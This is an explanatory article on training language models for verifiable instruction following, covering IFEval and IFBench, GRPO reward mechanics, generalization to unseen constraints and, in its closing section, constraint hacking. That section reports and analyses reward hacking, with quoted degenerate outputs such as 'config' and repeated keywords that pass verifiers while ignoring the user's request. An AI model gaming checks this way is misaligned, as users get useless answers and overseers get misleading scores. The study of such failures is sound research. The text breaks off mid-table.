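# Constraint hacking and poor generalization in reinforcement learning for verifiable instruction following

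## What is verifiable instruction following, and how are models trained on it?

Verifiable instruction following is a language model's ability to obey conditions on its output that a short computer program can check. Chatbot users often set such conditions, such as asking for an answer in at most 50 words, without commas, or with a certain product mentioned by name. Since 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to meet these conditions. The model tries out responses and learns from a numerical reward, which comes from the checking program. This training raises scores on the standard tests, but models can learn to pass the check while neglecting the question, and they can become much better at meeting the kinds of conditions they trained on than new kinds.

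### Requests, constraints and verifiers

A prompt of this sort combines a request, which is the task the user wants done, with a constraint, which is a condition on the form or wording of the response. In an example from *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026), a user types "explain Relativistic speed" and adds that every sentence should end with an emoji.

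A verifier is a program that checks whether a response meets a constraint. For the emoji constraint, it splits the response into sentences and returns 1 if they all end with an emoji and 0 otherwise. A verifier for a word limit counts the words and compares the total with the limit. Neither program checks whether the physics is correct. If every sentence ends with an emoji, three sentences about gardening get the same score of 1 from the emoji verifier as a careful explanation of time dilation.

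Many instructions can't be checked this way. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "write with a funny tone", which has no clear standard. Even checkable constraints can be misjudged. If a user wants an email to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that line in bold, a simple text comparison fails because of the formatting asterisks around the words, although most people would say the model complied.

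### IFEval

Zhou and colleagues at Google turned the idea into a benchmark called IFEval. It has 25 constraint types in nine groups, including keywords, length, letter case, punctuation, output language and layout. Most types are templates with blanks to fill in, such as "answer with at least N words" or "the letter L should appear N times". The benchmark has 541 prompts, each with one or more constraints. One prompt, reproduced in the UK AI Security Institute's *IFEval* documentation, combines a ban on commas with a minimum of three highlighted sections and a word count requirement.

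The team generated base prompts with one to three random constraints each, used a language model to remove the illogical prompts and then to reword the rest, and reviewed the results by hand. They filtered the prompts because random constraints can contradict each other (five paragraphs in under 20 words), and reworded them because a fixed phrasing would test familiarity with that phrasing.

IFEval reports prompt-level and instruction-level accuracy, each under strict and loose checking, for four scores in total. Prompt-level accuracy counts a prompt as a success only if the response meets every constraint in it, while instruction-level accuracy counts each constraint separately. Strict checking uses only the original response. Loose checking also uses edited copies, and only one version has to pass. The three possible edits are removing the asterisks used for bold and italics, removing the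 first line, and removing the last line. Applying them alone or in combination gives seven edited copies, or eight versions with the original. Removing the first line keeps an opening like "Sure, here it is:" from causing a failure. It can also let a response that exceeds its word limit pass, so Zhou and colleagues treat the loose score as a supplement to the strict one. In November 2023, GPT-4 met 83.6% of individual constraints under strict checking, but it met every constraint in only 76.9% of prompts, or 79.3% under loose checking.

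Laboratories adopted IFEval quickly because human raters are slow, expensive and hard to reproduce, and language models used as judges make errors of their own. A verifier takes almost no compute and gives the same result every time. By March 2024, the *InternLM2 Technical Report* (2024) was reporting an average of the four IFEval scores for InternLM2, a Chinese model. *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* explains why the model-sharing platform Hugging Face added IFEval to its public leaderboard: it tests whether models follow formatting instructions, not the content of their answers, which allows a rigorous metric. That is a fair reason for a leaderboard that has other tests for content, but a model can score high on IFEval and still give useless answers.

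### Turning the check into a reward

A model that has just finished pretraining can continue a text but makes a poor assistant. Developers fix this with further training, called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example responses. Direct preference optimization (DPO) then uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and shifts probability from the worse response to the better one. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response receives a score, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The scores used to come from a reward model, a separate network trained to predict which responses people prefer.

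Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024), in *Tülu 3*, replaced the reward model with a verification function and named the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Tülu 3 is a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, built on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose makers published the data and code along with the models. Their training objective is

$$\max_{\pi_\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(x)}\Big[\,v(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\big]\Big]$$

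Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and π_θ is the model in training (its "policy"). The first term, v, is the verifier's reward, which is 10 if the response passes and 0 if it does not. Lambert and colleagues picked the 10 after pilot runs and did not tune it further. The second term penalises drift from π_ref, the starting policy (the model before reinforcement learning). Drift is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is how far the model's probabilities for responses have moved from those of π_ref. It begins at zero and grows as the model comes to favour responses that the starting policy would rarely have produced. The coefficient β sets how strongly drift is penalised. Lambert and colleagues tried values as low as 0.001 and, for the model with 8 billion parameters, as high as 0.15; the final version of that model used 0.05.

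They optimized this reward with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older algorithm that trains a second network, the value model, to predict how much reward a response will earn. PPO makes a response more likely if it earns more than predicted and less likely if it earns less, and a clipping rule limits how much a single update can change the model. Responses that hit the length limit before finishing received a 10-point penalty.

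The training mixture had 29,946 prompts. Half of them, 14,973, carried constraints, and the other half were mathematics problems from two standard collections, GSM8K and MATH. The algorithm treats both halves the same way, with a 10-point reward for a pass. On the mathematics problems, the verifier compares the model's final answer with the known one, so a pass is decent evidence that the model did the task. A pass on a constraint prompt is evidence only that the response met the constraint. For those prompts, the KL penalty is the only part of the objective that could protect the quality of the answer, and it does so indirectly, by keeping the model close to an earlier version that presumably answered well.

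Lambert and colleagues combined requests from an older fine-tuning dataset with constraints from the list of types in IFEval, one of the benchmarks they used to guide development. Earlier training stages had also used this list. The SFT data included 29,980 prompts that GPT-4o wrote in the voices of many invented personas to cover the 25 types, and the DPO data included another 65,530 prompts that paired existing requests with IFEval constraints. The team screened its training data for prompts that overlapped with its benchmarks, but this doesn't rule out shared constraint types, so a model can be tested on a new prompt after practising its constraint type thousands of times.

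### The IF-RLVR recipe

Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), some of whom also worked on Tülu 3, developed the constraint half into a separate training method, IF-RLVR, in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They drew requests at random from the Tülu 3 SFT data and appended one to six constraints to each. They used a dictionary of conflicts to keep contradictory constraints out of the same prompt. The constraints came from IFEval and from a new set of training types described below. For the IFEval types, they widened the range of values that could fill the blanks, so a limit on sentences might be 35, where the benchmark never goes above 20. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The released set has 95,373, with up to five constraints each.

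With several constraints in a prompt, the reward becomes a sum:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i \cdot m_i \cdot w_i$$

Each v_i is the result from one verifier, and the multiplier m_i and weight w_i let the trainer count some constraints more than others. A response that meets three of five equally weighted constraints gets three fifths of the maximum reward.

In place of PPO, Pyatkin and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for mathematics. GRPO has no value model. It samples a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each against the others:

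$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(\mathbf{r})}{\mathrm{std}(\mathbf{r})}$$

The advantage Â_i of response i is the difference between its reward and the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Every token (word or piece of a word) in the response gets this advantage. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

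Suppose the model writes 16 responses to the relativity prompt, the group size Pyatkin and colleagues used, and eight of them end every sentence with an emoji. The mean is 0.5 and so is the standard deviation, so each passing response gets +1 and each failing one −1. A passing response that barely mentions relativity gets its +1 like the rest. Now suppose only one response passes. The mean falls to about 0.06, the standard deviation to about 0.24, and the lone success gets an advantage of nearly 4. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) lists this among the algorithm's biases: prompts where nearly all responses succeed or nearly all fail produce larger advantages. For constraint training this seems worth worrying about. On a hard constraint, one lucky pass pulls the model strongly towards whatever that response happened to look like, and a very short or empty response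 is often the easiest way to get lucky. (If all 16 responses earn the same reward, every numerator is zero and the prompt contributes nothing to the reward signal.)

Yoon and colleagues write the IF-RLVR reward as an average over constraints, while Pyatkin and colleagues write it as a sum. With equal weights, the two give identical advantages. All responses in a group face the same number of constraints, so the two rewards differ only by a constant factor, which the division in the advantage calculation cancels.

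GRPO normally has a KL penalty, weighted by β, as a separate term in its objective. Pyatkin and colleagues applied their recipe to both post-trained models, such as the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B, and base models. For base models trained to reason before answering, they set β to 0, so nothing in the objective held the model near its starting policy.

### IFBench and IFTrain

By 2025, models with as few as 2 billion parameters were scoring above 80% on IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues suspected that much of this performance came from training on the benchmark's 25 constraint types, so they collected types that models had not trained on. Some ideas came from people outside the author group, who had tried the constraints on chatbots. The researchers wrote others themselves to cover basic skills, and kept the constraints for which they could easily write a Python verifier.

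The resulting benchmark, IFBench, has 58 types of constraint in seven categories: count, ratio, words, sentence, format, copy and custom. Some are plausible user requests, such as keeping a response within a given word range. Others are closer to word games. One requires two declarative sentences for every question, and another requires each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. The authors concede that some constraints may look contrived because all of them must be automatically checkable.

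The test set has 300 prompts. Each adds one or two constraints to a request from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, except in the custom category, where each item is a complete task ("Count from 10 to 50 but only print multiples of 7"). The WildChat requests come from data held back from its public release, so that a model could not have seen them in training. People checked every pairing for compatibility, since a constraint about code makes no sense on a request for a summary. Samples were also reviewed to avoid prompts where a model could not satisfy both the request and the constraint. Scoring follows IFEval, with strict and loose accuracy. In a second, multi-turn version, the model is given an answer to the request and must rewrite it to fit the constraint.

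IFTrain, the companion training set, has 29 more constraint types with verifiers. They are meant as building blocks, such as copying a span of the prompt, putting every word in square brackets, avoiding full stops, or starting each sentence with a given word. IFTrain and IFBench are separate lists, but some constraints in one closely resemble constraints in the other.

| Training type in IFTrain | Test type in IFBench |
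|---|---|
| Put a keyword in the n-th sentence, as its m-th word | The same |
| Include a palindrome | Include at least ten palindromes of five or more characters |
| Use one keyword once and another twice | Use four keywords once, twice, three times and five times |
| Copy the text between two character positions | Copy the text between two word positions |

The "unseen" constraints therefore range from ones with no counterpart in training to at least one that is practically identical to a training constraint. A gain on IFBench after training on IFTrain is weaker evidence of general skill when it comes from a near-identical constraint than when it comes from one with no counterpart.

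For a few constraint types, the correct response does not answer the request. Two of the copying constraints in IFTrain explicitly require the model to repeat the request without answering it, and IFBench has similar ones. These constraints are a small minority, but because of them the training data sometimes rewards non-answers on purpose.

IFBench has since joined IFEval as a standard test. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports strict accuracy on both, and the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranks current models in its *IFBench Benchmark*. The training recipe has spread along with IFBench, but its design leaves open whether training on the 54 constraint types in IFEval and IFTrain produces a general ability to obey constraints or mostly 54 separate skills. It also leaves open whether a response that passes its verifiers still answers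 the request.

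## Does the skill carry over to constraints the model was not trained on?

In published experiments, a model's skill at following constraints transfers well to new values of a trained constraint, such as a limit of 12 sentences instead of 30, if the training values vary enough. The skill transfers partially to new types of constraint, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and little or not at all to requirements that no program can check, such as a funny tone.

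### The gap between IFEval and newer tests

The Tülu 3 paper (2024) found that the skill carried over poorly. Because IFEval had guided the model's development, the team wrote a second test, IFEval-OOD (for "out of distribution"), and kept it out of development. It has 52 constraint types that IFEval lacks, most of them attached to requests from WildChat. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 scored 82.4% on IFEval and 24.3% on IFEval-OOD. The 70-billion-parameter version did only slightly better, with 83.2% and 27.8%. Other models had similar gaps. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B Instruct, for example, scored 88.0% and 34.5%. The paper concluded that models with high IFEval scores had probably overfitted to it, meaning that they had learned its 25 constraint types and not a general ability to follow constraints. IFBench appears to be a later version of IFEval-OOD, since it includes all six sample constraints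 printed in the paper.

In 2025, Pyatkin and colleagues found that leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench. Zhang, Yin and colleagues later tested a range of open models on IFEval and IFBench in *Mitigating Exploration Bias in RL for Multi-Instruction Following* (2026). Under strict checking, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning mode off, scored 86.1% on IFEval and 28.0% on IFBench. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, which reasons before it answers, scored slightly lower on IFEval (83.7%) but more than twice as high on IFBench (59.6%).

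Scores have risen a lot since then. In late November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis's IFBench ranking with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9%. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, reports both IFEval and IFBench scores for the same models. The public GLM-4.5-Air, which it uses for comparison, scores 83.0% on IFEval and 33.6% on IFBench, a gap of 49 points. After its instruction-following stage, the Rufus-Air model scores 94.5% and 77.8%, a gap of 17 points, which is about two thirds smaller.

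A high IFBench score is weaker evidence of transfer now than it was in 2025. The constraint types and their verifiers are public, so developers can train on them. Goldstein, Belfer and colleagues (2026), in *LIFT*, openly added IFBench-style constraints to one experimental training mixture. With a commercial model, outsiders can't tell whether a score of 83% comes from general skill or from training on the same 58 types. Controlled experiments are more informative because their training data is known.

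### New values of a trained constraint

Pyatkin and colleagues trained Tülu 3 8B DPO on constraint templates, filling the blanks with values from one of three ranges: the same range as the test, a wider range that includes it, or a range that does not overlap it. With the non-overlapping range, the model might practise limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then be tested on limits of 1 to 20. Training on this range gave consistently lower IFEval scores than training on either of the others. The wider range matched the test range and often beat it, so a developer doesn't need to know the exact test values as long as the training range includes them.

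Training on limits that were too easy, rather than testing on new values, may explain some of the loss from the non-overlapping range. Few chatbot answers run past 30 sentences, so almost any response to "at most 30 sentences" will pass, which gives GRPO little training signal.

Models can also fail on familiar constraints when a detail changes slightly. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied the word limit in 48 IFEval prompts from 50 to 800 words in steps of 10. They used "at least", "at most" and "around" with each limit, which gave 10,944 prompts. Changing "at most 600" to "at most 610" made Qwen3-8B fail many prompts, and "around" caused the most trouble. However, unfamiliar values may not be the cause, since we don't know which limits Qwen3-8B was trained on.

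The same team built IFEval++, which gives each IFEval prompt ten variants. Some reword the prompt, some change a value or the task, and some add a harmless extra constraint. A model gets credit for a prompt only if it passes all ten. GPT-5's score falls from 95.9% on IFEval to about 78%, a relative drop of 18.3%, and the score of the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B drops by 61.8%. Part of this drop comes from the scoring rule. A model that had a 95.9% chance of passing each variant, independently of the others, would pass all ten only 66% of the time. GPT-5 scores higher than that, so its drop alone is not evidence that it finds the variants harder than the originals.

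### New types of constraint

The main test of transfer to new constraint types is to train a model on the types in IFEval and IFTrain and then measure its performance on IFBench. Several teams have done this, with some differences in the data they used and how they checked responses.

| Starting model | IFEval, before and after | IFBench, before and after | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B DPO | 81.1 → 92.2 | 25.5 → 44.6 | Pyatkin and colleagues |
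| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 74.7 → 89.1 | 31.3 → 45.9 | Pyatkin and colleagues |
| OLMo 2 instruct | 61.7 → 74.5 | 16.7 → 44.6 | Pyatkin and colleagues |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.6 → 84.1 | 18.5 → 35.1 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 71.9 → 90.0 | 27.7 → 39.5 | Zhang and colleagues |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2 → 76.4 | 27.0 → 43.0 | Goldstein and colleagues |

(The introduction to the IFBench paper gives slightly different figures for Tülu 3: 82.4 to 92.2 on IFEval and 28.9 to 45.9 on IFBench. Its "before" scores are those of the finished Tülu 3 model, not the DPO version.)

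IFBench scores rose by 12 to 28 points in every run, so the models learned more than the listed constraint types. Yoon and colleagues found a similar average gain across five model configurations, from 27.0% to 44.9%. But the trained models still failed more than half of the IFBench prompts, while most of the models passed at least 84% of the IFEval prompts.

The gains were also uneven. In the Tülu 3 run, the score for IFBench's "words" category rose from 7.0% to 48.1%, but the "count" category rose only from 45.3% to 53.1%. About half of the 13 constraint types in the words category closely resemble a type in IFTrain. For example, IFTrain has a ban on repeating any word, and IFBench has a cap on how often a word may recur. The words category had the biggest gain, but this overlap makes it weak evidence of transfer to truly new types. Yoon and colleagues also found the largest fall in response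 quality in this category, along with much shorter responses. A very short response is less likely to repeat a word or to break a rule that applies to every word, so some of the apparent transfer may come from writing shorter responses.

In one experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues trained on all 29 IFTrain constraint types plus 5, 10, 15, 20 or all 25 of the IFEval types. IFEval scores were highest with all 25, but IFBench scores depended much less on the number added, so practice on IFEval's types mostly helped with those types. The team still found that training on a larger and more varied set of types helped generalization.

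In another experiment, they varied the maximum number of constraints per prompt from one to six. Training with up to five or six gave better results than training with up to three, even though no test prompt has more than three. The best score on IFBench also came from training with more than one constraint per prompt. This may be because the model has to learn to combine constraints or, more simply, because a prompt with six constraints gives more practice than a prompt with one.

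They also left one category of IFEval constraints out of training at a time. Removing length or keyword constraints lowered the IFEval score most, while removing letter case or format constraints left it almost unchanged, near 90%. Skill with other constraints may carry over to case and format, or the model may have had little left to learn in those two categories. Before this training, Tülu 3 8B DPO already met 94.2% of the format constraints and 82.9% of the case constraints, compared with 68.6% of the length constraints.

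The choice of algorithm matters more for constraint types seen in training than for new ones. Pyatkin and colleagues compared GRPO with DPO by training with each on the same 31,751 prompts. For DPO, they collected responses from five models and paired responses that met every constraint with ones that failed at least one. Starting from the SFT version of Tülu 3, GRPO beat DPO by 8.9 points on IFEval (85.8% to 76.9%) but by only 3.4 points on IFBench (28.6% to 25.2%). Starting from the DPO version, GRPO led by 10 points on IFEval (89.7% to 79.7%) and 1.3 points on IFBench (30.6% to 29.3%).

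These prompts may also explain why GRPO scored so much lower on IFBench here than in the main run, where it scored 44.6%. The set included only prompts for which at least one of the five models had met every constraint, which favours easy prompts. Of the responses that met every constraint, 54% were to prompts with a single constraint and only 2% were to prompts with five.

Reasoning before answering seems to help with constraint types the model was not trained on. Pyatkin and colleagues trained base models with a template that asks for reasoning first, and compared them with post-trained models. On IFBench, Llama 3.1 8B reached 54.1% when trained this way, while its descendant Tülu 3 8B DPO reached 44.6%. For Qwen2.5-7B, the base model scored 53.7% and the instruct model 45.9%. On IFEval, the post-trained models did better, scoring 92.2% and 89.1% compared with 88.2% and 87.8% for the base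 models. However, the runs differed in more than reasoning. The base models could write up to 10,240 tokens, compared with 2,048 in the standard setup, and were trained without a KL penalty. *Rufus-Air* offers some further support, as its instruction-following stage brought larger gains after reinforcement learning on mathematics, science and puzzles than directly after SFT.

### Overfitting or difficulty?

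Pyatkin and colleagues take the gap between the two benchmarks as a sign that most models overfit to IFEval. The gap alone can't establish this, because IFBench is also harder. An IFEval constraint such as writing in lower case is easy for a model that has never practised it, but IFBench constraints such as including ten palindromes of at least five letters, or using only words whose lengths are prime numbers, would be hard for most people even with practice. A model with no special training on IFEval would therefore probably do worse on IFBench too.

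Better evidence of overfitting comes from an experiment in the Tülu 3 project. The team repeated supervised fine-tuning without the persona data, which included the prompts written to cover IFEval's types. The IFEval score fell from 72.8% to 53.6%, while the IFEval-OOD score went from 17.6% to 18.0%. The persona data had added 19 points on the familiar types and nothing on the others. The IF-RLVR runs with 5 to 25 added IFEval types point the same way. In both experiments the tests stayed the same and only the training data changed, so a difference in difficulty can't produce the result by itself. (It could still hide a small benefit, if the new constraints were so hard that a slightly better model failed them anyway.)

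Other results do suggest that a constraint's difficulty matters. Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy on each constraint type before and after training. Some types that began with very low accuracy hardly improved, even though the model had trained on them. If a model almost never meets a constraint, reinforcement learning has almost no successes to reward. When a prompt has several constraints and each earns the same reward, the model can also raise its total by getting better at the easy ones.

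To test this explanation, they first fine-tuned the model on 900 of its own successful responses to hard constraints, then ran the same reinforcement learning. The extra step raised its strict IFBench score from 35.1% to 39.2%. Adding larger rewards for constraints and combinations that the model rarely satisfied raised the score to 44.3%. Neither change added new constraint types to the training, so the nine-point gain came from learning the old ones better. Part of the shortfall on new types therefore comes from incomplete learning during training rather than from memorizing a benchmark.

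In IFBench's multi-turn version, the model only has to rewrite an existing answer to meet a constraint. After training on single-turn prompts, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct passed 71.7% of these rewriting tasks but only 45.9% of the single-turn prompts. The constraint types are equally unfamiliar in both versions, so much of this model's difficulty seems to come from answering the prompt and following the constraint at the same time. However, the model trained from the Qwen2.5-7B base did worse on rewriting (50.0%) than on single-turn prompts (55.8%).

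Models do overfit to the constraints they were trained on, but the 50-point gaps from 2025 overstate how much. A more accurate estimate would require training a model directly on the IFBench constraint types to see how high it can score when the constraints are familiar.

### Requirements no program can check

Users also ask for things like a certain tone, audience or line of argument. Three benchmarks cover such requirements by having a language model check each response against a list of criteria. AdvancedIF has 1,645 prompts with criteria written by experts. FollowBench makes a prompt harder by adding one constraint at a time. ComplexBench has 1,150 human-written prompts and combines a language model's judgments with programmed rules.

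Goldstein and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain data with GRPO for 180 steps. The model gained 16.0 points on IFBench but lost 1.8 on AdvancedIF (from 39.2% to 37.4%) and 0.8 on ComplexBench (from 32.4% to 31.6%). Losses this small could be noise, but a general improvement in following instructions should have raised the scores on these two benchmarks too.

Yoon and colleagues ran a broader comparison, with five model configurations and nine measures from the three benchmarks. Plain IF-RLVR beat the starting policy in only 14 of the 45 comparisons. The results for Tülu 3 8B DPO are typical in that most measures fell:

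| Measure | Starting policy | After IF-RLVR | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvancedIF: prompts with every criterion met | 27.69 | 28.44 | +0.75 |
| AdvancedIF: individual criteria met | 70.35 | 65.62 | −4.73 |
| FollowBench: prompts with every constraint met | 65.27 | 58.85 | −6.42 |
| FollowBench: individual constraints met | 75.35 | 72.22 | −3.13 |
| FollowBench: consecutive difficulty levels passed | 3.09 | 2.87 | −0.22 |
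| ComplexBench: Lexical | 58.46 | 54.18 | −4.28 |
| ComplexBench: Semantic | 60.80 | 56.43 | −4.37 |
| ComplexBench: Utility | 58.89 | 49.99 | −8.90 |
| ComplexBench: Format | 51.43 | 55.35 | +3.92 |

The small rise in the first row is within the variation between repeated runs, so only Format, the measure closest to the training constraints, clearly improves. Utility, which measures how useful the response is overall, falls the most. The fall in Lexical is more surprising, since many training constraints require including or avoiding particular words.

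The other five configurations showed a similar pattern, with Format improving in four and Lexical, Semantic and Utility falling in all five. On the other two benchmarks, AdvancedIF and FollowBench, the results depended on model size and reasoning. Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning got worse on all nine measures, whereas Qwen3-4B with reasoning improved on six, including all five from these two benchmarks. The share of AdvancedIF prompts on which it met every criterion rose from 41.1% to 44.6%. Training on checkable constraints can therefore help with broader instructions, but in these experiments it helped consistently for only one model.

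Multi-IF, a benchmark of multilingual conversations, tests a milder kind of transfer. Its constraints are checkable, but they accumulate over three turns. Zhang and colleagues found that training raised Qwen3-1.7B's score by 13.9 points on the first turn, 4.0 on the second and 2.5 on the third. The gains shrank less for the larger Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, from 13.0 points to 9.2 and then 8.3.

Developers can get better results by including requirements that code can't check in the training. *Rufus-Air* combines Python checks with criteria that a language model judges, and adds conversations of about six turns. Its instruction-following stage raised the AdvancedIF score from 45.5% to 62.9% and produced the 14-point gain on IFBench. *VERIF* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2025) also combined the two kinds of check and found improvement on constraint types outside its training data.

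## How do models pass the check without answering the request?

Models learn to write responses, such as a single word or a few keywords repeated over and over, that earn as much reward as a good answer and pass the verifier more reliably. Training therefore makes these responses more likely. This is constraint hacking, a form of reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. In controlled experiments, training on constraint verifiers lowers answer quality even on prompts where the model met the constraint before training.

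### Why training favours bare keywords

Suppose a user asks for an explanation of relativity that uses one keyword once and another twice. GRPO samples four responses. Two are full explanations, but one uses a keyword too often. The other two contain only the keywords.

| Response | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Full explanation, wrong keyword count | 0 | −1.73 |
| Full explanation, right keyword count | 1 | +0.58 |
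| Keywords only | 1 | +0.58 |
| Keywords only | 1 | +0.58 |

The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The advantage averages −0.58 for the two full explanations and +0.58 for the two keyword strings. The update therefore moves probability from explanations to keyword strings, although the verifier gives every passing response the same score.

The same holds for any group with a pass-or-fail reward. If p is the pass rate of the whole group and p_k is the pass rate of one kind of response, the average advantage of that kind is

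$$\bar{A}_k=\frac{p_k-p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}}$$

Training makes a kind of response more likely if it passes the check more often than the group as a whole. If full explanations passed as often as keyword strings, training would not push the model towards either. Constraint hacking should therefore be worst for constraints that full answers often break.

Many constraints are easier to break in a long response. Suppose each sentence has a 95% chance of obeying a rule about its wording. A 20-sentence response then passes only 36% of the time. With a rule against repeating words, the pass rate falls even faster, because each new word must differ from every earlier one.

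GRPO can only reward responses that the model samples, and a well-trained chatbot rarely answers with bare keywords. But it does sometimes write a slightly shorter answer than usual, and if shorter answers pass more often, repeated updates can gradually lead the model to very short ones. The penalty for a full answer that fails can also grow as full answers become rarer. If 15 of 16 responses are keyword strings that pass and the only full answer fails, that answer gets an advantage of −3.87.

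Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to describe what the reward leaves out. For a request x, a constraint c and a response y,

$$\log p(y\mid x,c)=\log p(c\mid x,y)+\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(c\mid x)$$

The last term does not depend on the response, so the best response maximizes the sum of the other two terms on the right. The first is high if the response meets the constraint, and the second is high if the response is a likely answer to the request alone. The reward uses the verifier in place of the first term but has no substitute for the second. The KL penalty isn't a substitute either, because it compares the model with the starting policy on the whole prompt, including the constraint.

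The missing term is measured by the likelihood of each response under the starting policy, given only the request. For Qwen3-1.7B without reasoning, the average log-likelihood per token fell from −1.50 before IF-RLVR to −5.91 after it, which means the typical token probability fell from about 22% to 0.3%. A low likelihood is a warning sign but doesn't prove that a response fails to answer the request, because a good answer that meets an odd constraint, such as an emoji after every sentence, would also be unlikely given the request alone.

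### What the responses look like

The 2024 Tülu 3 paper already reported the problem. Lambert and colleagues trained models on constraint prompts and found over-optimized responses in some of the runs that had drifted further from the starting policy. Over-optimization means training so far on a stand-in for quality that quality itself declines. Later papers printed many examples. One such paper is *IFDecorator* (2025), in which Guo, Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on constraint prompts.

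| Request | Constraint | Response after training | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain a Python function | Use no word more than five times | "config" | Yoon and colleagues |
| Define preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads | Write a list with "!?!?" as the bullet | The four terms, without definitions | Yoon and colleagues |
| Write a chapter of an alternate history of China's 1911 revolution | Use no word more than four times | "China" | Goldstein and colleagues |
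| Count the solutions of an equation | Nest quotation marks three levels deep | Numbers in quotation marks, counting up past 400 | Goldstein and colleagues |
| Find the most profitable discount for a flower shop | Write at least 972 words, include five keywords and highlight six sections | The keywords in bold, over and over | Pyatkin and colleagues |
| Say whether a restaurant review is positive, and why | Use capitals, few Ys and at least two italic phrases | "IT IS *ITALIC TEXT* OF *TEXT* IS SO *TEXT* OF THE DAY" | Guo and colleagues |

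The form of the hack depends on the constraint. A limit on repetition favours saying almost nothing, while a minimum length favours padding. If the instruction contains a sample of the required format, the model can copy the sample, as in the restaurant example.

The constraint in the Python example was easy enough to meet with a real answer. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B passed the verifier with a short, ordinary explanation of the function, which got a quality rating of 7 out of 10. After training, the model answered "config", which also passed but got a 1.

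Guo and colleagues sorted the hacks they saw into four patterns:

- copying a placeholder, such as writing the word "title" in double angle brackets instead of an actual title
- filling a list with dummy items
- repeating a letter or word to reach a required count
- copying section markers without writing the sections

They then wrote trap prompts that invite these shortcuts, and rules for each prompt to detect the expected hacks. Their hack rate is the share of trap prompts where the response matches at least one rule. The trap prompts did not affect the reward, so the model could not learn to avoid detection.

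When programs alone set the reward, the hack rate peaked at 65.7%. Adding criteria judged by a language model, such as writing style, lowered the rate only slightly. Without a separate check on whether the response fulfilled the user's intent, training produced a model that scored 90.0% on IFEval but still had a high hack rate.

The trap prompts were designed to elicit hacks, so the 65.7% figure doesn't estimate how often the model hacks ordinary prompts. The rules can also miss hacks that don't fit the four patterns. For example, a one-word answer like "config" contains no placeholder, dummy list or repetition.

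### How much the answers suffer

The evidence from Tülu 3 is suggestive but indirect. Lambert and colleagues found that a lower KL penalty let the model drift further from its starting point, and that more drift usually went with a lower average score across their benchmarks. However, the runs they plotted were trained on grade-school mathematics, and in one set of those runs the model that drifted furthest had the best average. They also report that some runs of the 8-billion-parameter model reached 84.8% on IFEval, above the released model's 82.4%, but tended to do worse on other tests.

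Pyatkin and colleagues measured the effect of constraint training more directly. They showed GPT-4.1 the IFEval and IFBench prompts without their constraints and had it rate how well the responses answered the requests. On both benchmarks, the starting policy got higher ratings than the trained model, although the trained model met more constraints.

They also ran the models on AlpacaEval 2, in which a language model compares a model's answers to ordinary user requests with those of a reference model. The resulting win rate is adjusted so that longer answers don't get an advantage. IF-RLVR lowered the win rate of Tülu 3 8B DPO from 33.5% to 21.3%. Scores on more objective tests changed much less. The model lost 2.3 points on MMLU, a test of knowledge, and 1.1 on GSM8K mathematics problems, and gained 0.2 on the reasoning test BIG-Bench Hard. The damage was therefore mostly to open-ended answers,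 as one would expect if the model had learned to neglect the request.

The Qwen2.5-7B model scored only 1.1% on AlpacaEval 2 after IF-RLVR, but this doesn't clearly show that IF-RLVR harmed it, because it started as a base model and there is no score from before IF-RLVR to compare with. It also did badly on tests that have little to do with constraints, such as GSM8K, where it scored 15.3%.

Verifier rewards don't always hurt chat quality. The finished Tülu 3 8B started from the same DPO model, and its AlpacaEval 2 win rate rose slightly, from 33.5% to 34.5%. But its constraint training had much less effect, raising IFEval by only 1.3 points, compared with 11.1 in the IF-RLVR run, and half of its training prompts were mathematics problems.

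Goldstein and colleagues tracked response length while training Qwen2.5-7B on IFTrain. The reward was 1 when a response met every constraint in the prompt and 1/256 otherwise. Every ten steps, they sampled 200 responses to held-out prompts.

| Training step | Median length | High-scoring responses under 30 words, as a share of all responses |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 114 words | – |
| 180 | 28.5 words | 28.5% |
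| 390 | 18 words | 38% |

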